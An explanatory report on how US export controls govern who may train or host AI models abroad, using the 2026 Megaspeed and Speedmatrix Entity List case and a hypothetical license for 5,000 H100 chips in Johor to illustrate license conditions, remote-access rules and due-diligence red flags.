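# Export license conditions on who may train or host AI models abroad

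## How US export law reaches chips, software and models abroad

The United States uses export licensing to limit who may train, run or host AI models abroad, and for what purposes. It does this mainly by controlling hardware. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that train and run large models. A foreign company that wants to buy, resell or rent out the most powerful of these chips may need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes these rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS began its current series of rules on AI chips in October 2022 and has since extended them to data centers, rented computing power and, in one case, AI models themselves.

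### A Malaysian company and its chips

Much of this law applies to companies that may have no office or staff in the United States. A current example is Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, a Malaysian company that belongs to Megaspeed International of Singapore. Tan reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026) that Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a tenant that brings its own servers and AI chips into other companies' data centers. According to a New York Times report that Tan cites in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a data center in Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company.

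Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026). A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit on rented computing power. Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as collateral, and its imports of Nvidia chips began within a week.

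Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records, and The Straits Times published the findings in *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Speedmatrix's largest orders included 2,362 servers with Nvidia's H100 chip for $578 million and 2,248 servers with the newer H200 for $547 million. A separate agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules. The matching number suggests that the hardware was bought for one customer, but Reuters could not establish which orders were completed, who ended up using all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained any US licenses the deals required.

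US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was routing restricted chips to buyers in China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies on its Entity List, a public list of parties that others may not supply without a license. The requirement applies "for all items subject to the EAR", and BIS will review any application with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not find that diversion had occurred. Much of the coverage blurs this distinction. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba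 calls the listing of Apex an error that it will contest.

Malaysia's investment authority soon prepared a notice advising every data center operator not to host or serve the listed companies. DayOne, a Singapore data center company that leased 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, told its lenders within days that it was ending the lease, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

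Suspicion about Speedmatrix covers two kinds of conduct. The first is that someone reexported its chips from Malaysia to China, which US law has restricted for years. The second is that the chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba's engineers used them remotely from China. Until November 2026, BIS had mostly treated such use as outside its rules.

### What "subject to the EAR" means

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, and lists them in § 734.3 of those regulations. The list includes everything physically inside the United States, even goods in transit between two other countries, and "all U.S. origin items wherever located". It also includes some foreign-made goods, through two routes described below.

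Whether an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) does not depend on who holds it, and the item remains subject to them when it is moved or resold. A server built in California is still subject to the EAR in Johor, Malaysia, under its third owner. A company with no US presence can therefore come under US export law by acquiring an item that is already subject to it.

US export rules apply in addition to local law. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to export, reexport or transship high-performance US chips. Under § 734.12 of the EAR, complying with one country's rules does not excuse breaking the other's, so a company moving such chips out of Malaysia may need permission from both governments. Under § 734.11, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also investigate abroad by demanding information and checking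 shipments after delivery, though its officials must act with due care in the host country and follow that country's laws as far as possible.

Published software and information are outside the EAR. Software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution, so an open-weight AI model released on those terms is also outside the EAR. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The exclusion does not cover the chips that run it, which partly explains why most US limits on training and hosting apply to hardware.

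### Foreign goods with American parts

Under the de minimis rule, a product made outside the United States is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up more than a set percentage of its value. Content counts as controlled if it would itself need a license for the same destination. An item at or below the threshold is not subject to the EAR on this ground. The threshold is usually 25 percent, but it is 10 percent for destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

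Suppose a Malaysian factory builds a $300,000 server for a customer in China, using $30,000 of controlled American-made parts. Those parts make up 10 percent of the server's value, which is below the rule's limit. If the server instead contains $200,000 of American-made AI chips, the share is about 67 percent, and the whole server is subject to the EAR. Because the chips account for most of the cost of an AI server, such machines rarely fall below the limit.

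Some foreign-made goods are subject to US export law however little American content they contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content* removes the minimum-content allowance for certain high-performance computers that contain American semiconductors. BIS made a similar change in November 2026 for AI chips bound for data centers that serve Chinese customers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

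### Chips made abroad with American technology

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia never enters the United States and may contain little American-made content. The foreign direct product rule addresses this situation by making a foreign-made item subject to the EAR because of the technology used to produce it.

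The version for AI chips is § 734.9(h), the advanced computing rule. It has a product test and a destination test, and an item must meet both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* gives two ways to meet the product test:

- The chip is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. American chip-design software is the obvious case.
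- The chip comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US technology, or that contains a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

Either way, the chip must also belong to a controlled class, chiefly advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Leading AI chips are hard to make without American design tools or factory equipment, so the product test excludes very few of them.

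In the text BIS posted in November 2024, the destination test covered chips bound for certain groups of countries, as well as chips bound anywhere for companies that were headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. A Taiwanese-made H100 sold in 2024 to a Malaysian company with no such parent would have met the product test but not the destination test, unless the seller knew it was going on to China. In January 2025 BIS replaced the list with the words "Destined to any location worldwide" as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger global licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left lawyers unsure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed most of the scheme but kept the worldwide wording, as Morrison Foerster note. A chip of this class made with American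 technology is therefore now subject to the EAR wherever it is headed.

Whether an item subject to US export law needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Since November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the parties meet certain reporting duties. Under this provision, an American cloud company could receive a server in Johor without a license, but a Singapore-owned competitor there could not.

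### The terms that decide whether a license is needed

An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport* moves an item from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* changes an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country. A California supplier that ships a server to Speedmatrix is exporting it. If Speedmatrix then sends the server to Shenzhen, that is a reexport. If Speedmatrix sells it to a company in Kuala Lumpur, or puts it to a different use without moving it, that is an in-country transfer.

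Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a *deemed export* under § 734.13. Releasing it abroad to a national of a third country is a *deemed reexport* under § 734.14. Letting a person inspect the material, or discussing it with them, can count as a release. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of software that machines run and people cannot readily read.

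An *ECCN*, or export control classification number, identifies an item's place on the US control list. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. Computers containing such chips fall under 4A090. The letter D marks software and E marks technology. The AI Diffusion Rule created 4E091 for the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the November 2026 rule deleted that entry. An item without its own entry is called EAR99 and usually needs no license, though it remains subject to the EAR. Speedmatrix's Entity List entry therefore covers EAR99 items too, because it applies to all items subject to the EAR, including ordinary American software that anyone else in Malaysia could buy freely.

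A *license exception* is a standing permission to make a transaction that would otherwise need a license, provided the parties meet its conditions. License Exception ACM, for example, covers transfers of AI chips between private companies for development, production or storage, so that chips can move through the supply chain. Companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries cannot use it.

*Country Group D:5* is the EAR's list of those countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 members in early 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, and many of the AI rules add Macau. In this report, a *restricted company* is one headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or one whose ultimate parent is. Apex is registered in Singapore but belongs to Alibaba, so it is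 a restricted company.

*Knowledge* includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS may infer that awareness from a party's decision to ignore warning signs. A seller who ships to Malaysia and avoids asking who the customer's customer is may have knowledge under this definition.

None of these definitions fits well when an engineer in Hangzhou rents time on a server in Johor, because the chip stays in place and the engineer receives only the results. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power in this way was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS similarly took the view that foreign users could run software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they could not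 download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. For a Chinese developer that could not buy an H100, renting one in Malaysia was the obvious alternative. The remote access rule of November 2026 limits this option by requiring licenses for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. BIS also made claims in that rule about the legal status of earlier deployments, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

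### How BIS measures a chip

The rules need a number for how powerful a chip is, and BIS uses *total processing performance*, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023 into the simpler form that sorts chips largely by this figure. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Training and running a model consists mostly of these operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes the 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the maker's data sheet. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result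 counts.

Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for the version of the H100 used in large servers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Total processing performance (TPP) excludes the shortcut, so the rate used to calculate it is half as high, about 989.5 trillion.

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same answer. The result also agrees with the rough conversions in the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie put that rule's country quota of 790 million TPP at about 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip.

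A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Some chips with a lower TPP also fall under 3A090.a because they have high performance for their size. BIS also adds up TPP across whole facilities, and the remote access rule applies above 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Speedmatrix ordered 2,362 H100 servers at about $245,000 each, a price consistent with the standard eight-chip design. If each server has eight chips, the order comes to 18,896 chips and roughly 299 million TPP.

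### Where a limit on training or hosting can sit

A company that wants to know whether it may host a model for a particular customer has to look in three places.

The regulations themselves are the most visible form of control. A published license requirement binds everyone who deals in the item, and anyone can read it. One example is the requirement to get a license before supplying advanced AI chips to restricted companies, even in third countries. It dates from November 17, 2023, according to guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued on May 31. An Entity List entry is also a published requirement, tied to a named party.

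BIS can also attach conditions to individual licenses that apply after the chips are shipped, such as which customers may use them or what the operator must report. Identical servers in neighboring buildings can therefore carry different restrictions. Outsiders seldom learn these conditions because US law keeps most licensing information confidential.

BIS can also require a single company to get a license for specified exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The requirement does not apply to the company's competitors, and BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments on it. In June 2026, BIS used this power for AI models instead of chips in a letter to the AI developer Anthropic.

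A data center landlord in Johor could read the regulations and the Entity List in an afternoon. It would have to get the other information it needs from its tenant and the tenant's suppliers, and would depend on them to answer fully.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: first rule in the current series on advanced AI chips
- October 2023: revised chip rule, in force from November 17
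- April 2024: corrections to the chip rule
- October 2024: validated end-user program for data centers
- December 2024: additions to the foreign direct product rules
- January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule
- May 2025: announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule
- January 2026: case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China, in a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)
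- May 2026: guidance on companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau
- June 2026: letter to Anthropic
- July 2026: wider license exceptions for the United Arab Emirates, the subject of Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026)
- November 19, 2026: remote access rule, and formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule
- November 23, 2026: Entity List additions for Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related companies

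## What a license condition is and whom it binds

A license condition is a term in an export license that limits what the parties may do with the licensed item. It can apply for years after delivery, and to companies that never dealt with BIS. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4813) lets the Commerce Department impose conditions on both "United States persons and foreign persons".

### What the exporter declares

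Suppose a California supplier wants to sell 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a Malaysian-owned data center operator in Johor. The sale needs a license because the operator has no American parent.

The supplier applies to BIS for a license and names each party by its role. According to the form's instructions, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, the *ultimate consignee* is the party that will receive the chips, and it cannot be a bank or a freight forwarder. The forwarder is an *intermediate consignee*. The supplier also names the purchaser, and the end user if that is a different company. It then describes the end use in detail, and BIS does not accept vague entries such as "research".

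These roles fit a rented data center badly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A tenant uses the chips over a network but never receives them, so the supplier may name the operator as end user and leave the tenants off the form. BIS closed this gap for one class of chips bound for China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which requires a separate list of certain remote users.

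BIS may also require a signed statement from the operator. The eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* generally requires the statement only for certain military equipment, but BIS can demand it for other applications case by case. The signer must have authority over how the company uses the goods. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* requires the operator to describe its intended use and promise to tell the supplier promptly if the facts or its intentions change. The operator must also promise not to resell or reexport the chips in ways that contradict the statement, and acknowledge that a false statement can lead to a fine or imprisonment.

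### How the departments review it

The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Defense and State have the most direct interest in AI chips, which BIS controls partly for "regional stability", a category that concerns both departments. Energy's main concern is nuclear proliferation. BIS's *Part 750* sets a deadline for each step:

1. BIS has 9 days after registering the application to check it and refer it to the other departments.
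2. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If it gives no reasoned recommendation in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote within 11 days.
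5. A dissenting department has another 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, which also has 11 days to vote.
6. The last appeal, again within 5 days, goes to the President.

These periods add up to 90 days, the overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. The wait can be longer because several activities don't count toward the limit. One is a pre-license check, in which officials verify that the foreign recipient is genuine and reliable. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account.

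Conditions usually enter at the second step, when a department recommends approval only on certain terms. BIS can then ask the supplier to accept them, and the review period can be paused while they negotiate. Conditions can also lead BIS to reconsider an application it plans to deny. Its notice of intent to deny must identify any changes or restrictions that would allow this, and the supplier has 20 days to respond. BIS may pause the process so that the supplier can get the foreign parties' agreement to the changes. This may be the Johor operator's only chance to influence terms that it will have to follow.

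An "is-informed" letter, by contrast, can impose a license requirement without this review. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that such letters need no formal sign-off from the other three departments (S&P Global, 2026).

### The starting point for a decision

The regulations set a review policy for each kind of application. Under a *presumption of approval*, reviewers expect to grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a *presumption of denial*, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. *Case-by-case review* favors neither outcome.

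The review standard affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast 100 more applications a year. It kept the presumption of denial for sales of the same chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. None of the three standards guarantees a result, and an approval under any of them can carry conditions.

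### Types of condition

Individual licenses are confidential, so outsiders have to infer the types of condition from published rules and from examples BIS has given. Eight types matter most for AI chips.

| Type | What it forbids or demands |
|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | The operator may use the chips only for stated work, such as civilian cloud services. |
| Permitted users | Only named companies may use the chips, or companies of a stated nationality or ownership may not. |
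| Fixed location | The chips must stay at a named site. |
| No resale or transfer | The operator may not sell the chips or hand them over without new permission. |
| Remote access | The operator must screen customers who connect over a network and refuse some of them. |
| Physical and cyber security | The operator must protect the building, the hardware and the network against theft and intrusion. |
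| Reporting | The operator or supplier must regularly tell BIS where the chips are or who uses them. |
| Inspection | The operator must let officials or auditors count the chips and examine records. |

Some limits apply even when the license does not mention them, because a license covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application. For this reason, BIS stopped routinely writing "no military end use", "no resale" and similar terms into licenses on December 8, 2014. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) explains that a license does not permit resale unless the applicant asked for it. The same applies to access by nationals of embargoed countries. BIS still writes out such terms in some cases, for example when an application leaves open whether the use is civilian or military. Reviewers also tend to add conditions when an application uses phrases like "including but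 not limited to", which they take as a sign that the applicant has not settled its plans.

A fixed-location condition adds a limit that the operator would not otherwise face, so BIS has to state it if it wants the chips to stay in one building. Moving a server across Johor is not an in-country transfer if the same company keeps using it for the same work. Part 750 also lets a consignee change its address within the same country without a replacement license.

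Through remote-access conditions, BIS could control remote use at a licensed data center long before the remote access rule of November 2026. At the time, BIS treated rented computing power as outside the EAR, but a license for the chips could restrict who connected to them.

Promises in an application can have a similar effect to conditions. A recipient of the China chips that rents out computing power must promise not to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed end users without BIS's permission, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). If an applicant makes a false or misleading representation to get a license, the license is void from the day BIS issued it, and every shipment under it counts as unlicensed.

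Some licenses also include *riders*, which contain explanations or reminders but impose no requirements of their own. A rider still has legal weight because it puts the exporter on notice of its contents, so the exporter would struggle to plead ignorance of them.

### How a condition reaches a company that did not apply

The supplier is the *licensee* and is responsible for all the license's terms, except those directed at another party. Under § 750.7(d) of the EAR, it must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. If the license requires it, the supplier must also get their written acknowledgment. The Johor operator would normally learn of its obligations this way, and if it signed an acknowledgment, it would find it hard to deny later that it knew about them.

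The conditions get their legal force from two of the EAR's ten general prohibitions, set out in BIS's *Part 736*. General Prohibition Nine says "You may not violate terms or conditions of a license". It does not limit "you" to the licensee or to Americans, and it does not require the violator to have known of the condition. BIS's 2014 guidance describes a condition as a requirement on "the parties to the transaction named on the license". That clearly includes the operator but may leave out tenants the license does not name.

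General Prohibition Ten reaches further, but it applies only to those who know, in the EAR's broad sense of the word, that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with an item. They may not buy, use, store, finance, transport or service the item. BIS's *Part 764*, in a passage about goods sent illegally to Libya, confirms that the prohibition applies to every person, "including a non-U.S. Third Party". A bank that lends against the Johor chips could break US law by continuing after it learns of a breach, as could the landlord or a company that repairs the servers.

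The position of remote tenants is less certain. A tenant that knowingly exceeds a license's limits appears to be "using" an item in breach of Prohibition Ten, but it could argue that it only bought a service outside the EAR. An operator can reduce the uncertainty by copying the relevant conditions into its rental contracts, so that tenants know of them and have a separate contractual duty to comply.

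The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule amended ten parts of the EAR, but not parts 736 or 750, so these mechanisms still work as they did before November 2026.

### A hypothetical license for 5,000 chips

Suppose BIS approves the Johor sale with the following invented conditions:

1. The operator may use the chips only to rent computing power to commercial customers for civilian work.
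2. The chips must stay in the building that the application names.
3. The operator may not give remote access to any restricted company, or to anyone located in a D:5 country or Macau. It must require its tenants to observe the same limit.
4. Every three months the operator must send BIS a list of its tenants and the number of chips each one used. It must also admit US inspectors on request.

The application names the operator as the end user and says nothing about individual tenants.

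| Act | Result |
|---|---|
| The operator trains its own chatbot on idle chips. | Breach of condition 1, which allows only rental to customers. |
| A tenant uses its share to develop targeting software for an army. | Breach of condition 1, because the work is not civilian. |
| The operator moves 800 chips to a second site that it owns in Kuala Lumpur. | Breach of condition 2, although the user and the use stay the same. |
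| The operator rents 400 chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. | Breach of condition 3. |
| A Thai tenant secretly resells its computing time to a company in Shenzhen. | The access violates condition 3. Who is liable depends on the facts. |
| A tenant will not disclose who it is, and the operator leaves it off the quarterly list. | Breach of condition 4 by the operator. |
| The operator sends an accurate list two weeks late. | Breach of condition 4, even if every tenant was allowed. |
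| A tenant downloads the model it has trained and runs it in Vietnam. | No breach of these four conditions, which do not cover model weights. |
| The operator sells 50 chips to a local dealer. | Breach of condition 2 once the chips leave the building. The license would not cover the sale in any case, because the application did not ask for permission to resell. |

The rental to the Singapore subsidiary shows how a condition can be stricter than the general rules. At 15,832 TPP each, 400 H100s total about 6.3 million TPP, roughly half the 12 million at which the remote access rule begins to apply. If the operator had no other restricted customers, that rule would not require a license for this rental, but Condition 3 would still forbid it.

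The Thai resale is harder. If the rental contract passed on the limit, the tenant knew about it, and there is a strong case against the tenant under General Prohibition Ten, subject to the argument about services. The operator will say that it gave access to a Thai company and was deceived. That defense would fail if the condition said "must prevent access", but the operator could still argue it if the condition said "may not give access". The defense would be much weaker if the operator had ignored warning signs, such as logins from Shenzhen.

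### When the use, the license or the owner changes

The operator needs new permission to start training its own models, because the license covers only the use stated in the application. The supplier can apply for a *replacement license* for the same goods and recipient. A change of use can also create a license requirement where there was none before. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule applies to later changes in how a data center uses its chips, even if the current holder had no part in the original export.

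A license normally lasts four years. When it expires, the supplier can no longer ship under it, but the operator still appears to be bound by its conditions. Under section 750.7(i), the conditions end when the goods qualify for a license exception or no longer need a license. If BIS removed Malaysia from its list of higher-risk countries and no other rule required a license, the four conditions would lapse, but BIS could still punish earlier breaches. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke a license at any time without notice, and order the return of chips already on their way.

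If the operator only changes its name, BIS can approve the new name on the existing license, but if another company has bought the operator, part 750 calls for a new application. That requirement mainly affects chips not yet shipped. For chips already in Johor, a sale of the operator's shares leaves the same legal entity in possession, but a buyer of the data center itself becomes a new end user, so that sale is an in-country transfer and may need its own license. If the supplier is sold, it can transfer its license only once, with BIS's written approval, and only to a company under US jurisdiction.

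### Why outsiders rarely see the conditions

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires the government to withhold license applications, licenses and licensing decisions from the public, even in response to freedom-of-information requests. The Secretary of Commerce may release the information only after determining that release is in the national interest. A 1987 appeals case, available on Justia, concerned the department's refusal under an earlier law to disclose even who held export licenses.

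Congress and its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, can see the files. Congressional committees also receive reports that list applicants, end users, values and decisions, according to the statute's text on CustomsMobile. A committee may not publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest.

The secrecy provision restricts the government and does not stop a company from describing its own license. Public knowledge of conditions therefore comes largely from company announcements, officials' remarks and leaks, any of which may leave out important terms. Nobody outside the government can count how many licenses restrict remote access, and a company's silence about a condition is not evidence that the license lacks it. Even the operator may not know the full terms, because the supplier only has to pass on the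 conditions that apply to the operator.

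## Licenses triggered by what a model is for

Part 744 of the EAR requires an exporter to get a license for an item it could otherwise ship freely if it knows that the item is for certain prohibited end uses or end users. Lawyers call these rules *catch-all controls* because they can apply to anything subject to the EAR, from an AI server to an ordinary laptop.

In May 2025 BIS announced that the catch-all controls could apply to training AI models. It is hard to say what a large model is for, because most are general-purpose and their developers cannot foresee everything users will do with them.

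### The prohibited purposes

Counsel Stack's *Part 744* lists sections 744.2 to 744.5 as covering nuclear weapons, missiles and drones, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear propulsion for ships. BIS groups these as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It added controls on military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) because the Export Control Reform Act calls for controls on Americans' dealings with foreign military intelligence services.

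Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, an exporter needs a license if it knows, at the time of the export, that the item is intended "entirely or in part" for either of two things:

- A *military-intelligence end user* is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed forces or national guard. For China, BIS names the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, but other Chinese bodies can also qualify.
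- A *military-intelligence end use* is work on munitions or other controlled military items, such as developing, operating or repairing them, in support of such an organization.

The section applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. It can also impose the license requirement by letter. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that BIS used this power against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

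### The three scenarios in the May 2025 statement

BIS issued its guidance on AI training on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes three situations that may require a license. In each, the training is for or on behalf of a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and someone knows that the model will serve a WMD or military-intelligence purpose.

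| Situation | Who needs the license | What they must know, besides the model's prohibited purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sends AI chips to a foreign cloud provider. | The supplier, or whoever else exports, reexports or transfers the chips | The provider will use them to train a model for such a party. |
| The end use or end user of chips already at the provider changes. | Whoever makes the transfer, often the provider | The new user will train a model for such a party. |
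| A US person supports the training. | The US person | Their work will or may assist the training. |

In the earlier example, a supplier sells 5,000 H100s to a data center operator in Johor. Under the first scenario, the sale's legality depends on what the supplier knows when it ships the chips. The original sale does not become illegal if the operator takes on a Chinese military contractor a year later.

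In the second scenario, the responsibility shifts to the operator. If the operator itself starts training models for the contractor, it has changed the end use of its chips, which BIS treats as an in-country transfer. The case is less clear if the operator only rents out the chips and the contractor does the training. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was outside the EAR, so the operator could argue that it had transferred nothing. BIS presented the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions, but did not say which ones or how far it departed from them.

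The third scenario relies on § 744.6, which restricts what US persons may do even when no US product is involved. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* defines prohibited support to include any contract, service or employment, including financing and repair work, that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of the prohibited purposes. An American engineer at a foreign data center could therefore need a personal license to help train a model for Chinese military intelligence, even if the chips are not subject to the EAR.

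Section 744.6's exemptions for clerical work and for Americans employed by companies from the United States and certain other countries apply only to a separate set of rules about chip factories. BIS proposed in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* to extend its controls to support for more military and intelligence bodies, but as of August 2026, § 744.6 still covered only military intelligence and WMD.

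### Disagreement over what the statement covers

Law firms disagree about how much training the statement covers. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* ties the license requirement to military-intelligence applications. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes the trigger as knowledge that the model will be used for companies from arms-embargoed countries. Taken literally, Crowell & Moring's description would cover training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer.

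The text supports the narrower reading. BIS states the condition about WMD and military intelligence in the sentence that introduces all three scenarios. Each scenario then mentions knowledge that the training is for a party from a D:5 country but does not repeat the first condition, so a quick reader could miss it.

The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the warning also covers inference (running a finished model), though the three scenarios mention only training. The catch-all controls are not limited to training, so a supplier would need a license to send chips to Chinese military intelligence for either purpose.

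### How a warning sign becomes knowledge

Few suppliers will see a contract that mentions military intelligence, so most cases would depend on what BIS can infer about a supplier's knowledge. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, which BIS can infer from a party's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. This standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and resembles the one in US law on foreign bribery, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. In 2004, BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, but the current definition still depends on what the party knew or avoided learning.

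BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains what a seller should do:

1. Look for *red flags*, or warning signs, in the information it already has. If there are none, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate.
2. If there is a red flag, ask about the end use, the end user and the destination.
3. Reconsider the sale in light of the answers. If they explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead.
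4. If they do not, abandon the sale or put the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

The seller also must not block information that would normally reach it, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's.

On the day of the policy statement, BIS published 11 additional warning signs for AI chips in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

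- The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022.
- The customer did receive some before then, but its orders have since risen sharply.
- The customer gives only a residential address for an order too large for personal use.
- The company has little or no online presence, or the English version of its website differs suspiciously from the others.
- The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
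- The named recipient is a business with no obvious need for many AI chips, such as a freight forwarder or a bank.
- The customer shares an address with a party on a US restricted list, or has a similar one.
- The end user's address is not its own premises but, for example, a virtual office.
- The purchaser's address is in a country where AI chips need a license.
- The data center cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
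- A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The first two signs apply to almost every company that has expanded in AI since 2022, including ordinary ones, so they are much less informative than the last two, which are more specific. A genuine data center should at least be able to answer the question about power and cooling.

BIS also listed seven due diligence steps for suppliers dealing with new customers and cloud providers:

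1. Check when the customer was incorporated, especially if it was after October 2022.
2. Find out who owns it and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
3. Check that the order fits its line of business.
4. Tell it that the chips are subject to the EAR and which destinations need a license.
5. Get a signed certification that names the parties and the end use, and rules out WMD and military-intelligence purposes.
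6. Get written confirmation from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS recommends a site visit or an independent audit as well.
7. Find out whether the data center can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers, and look more closely if it can.

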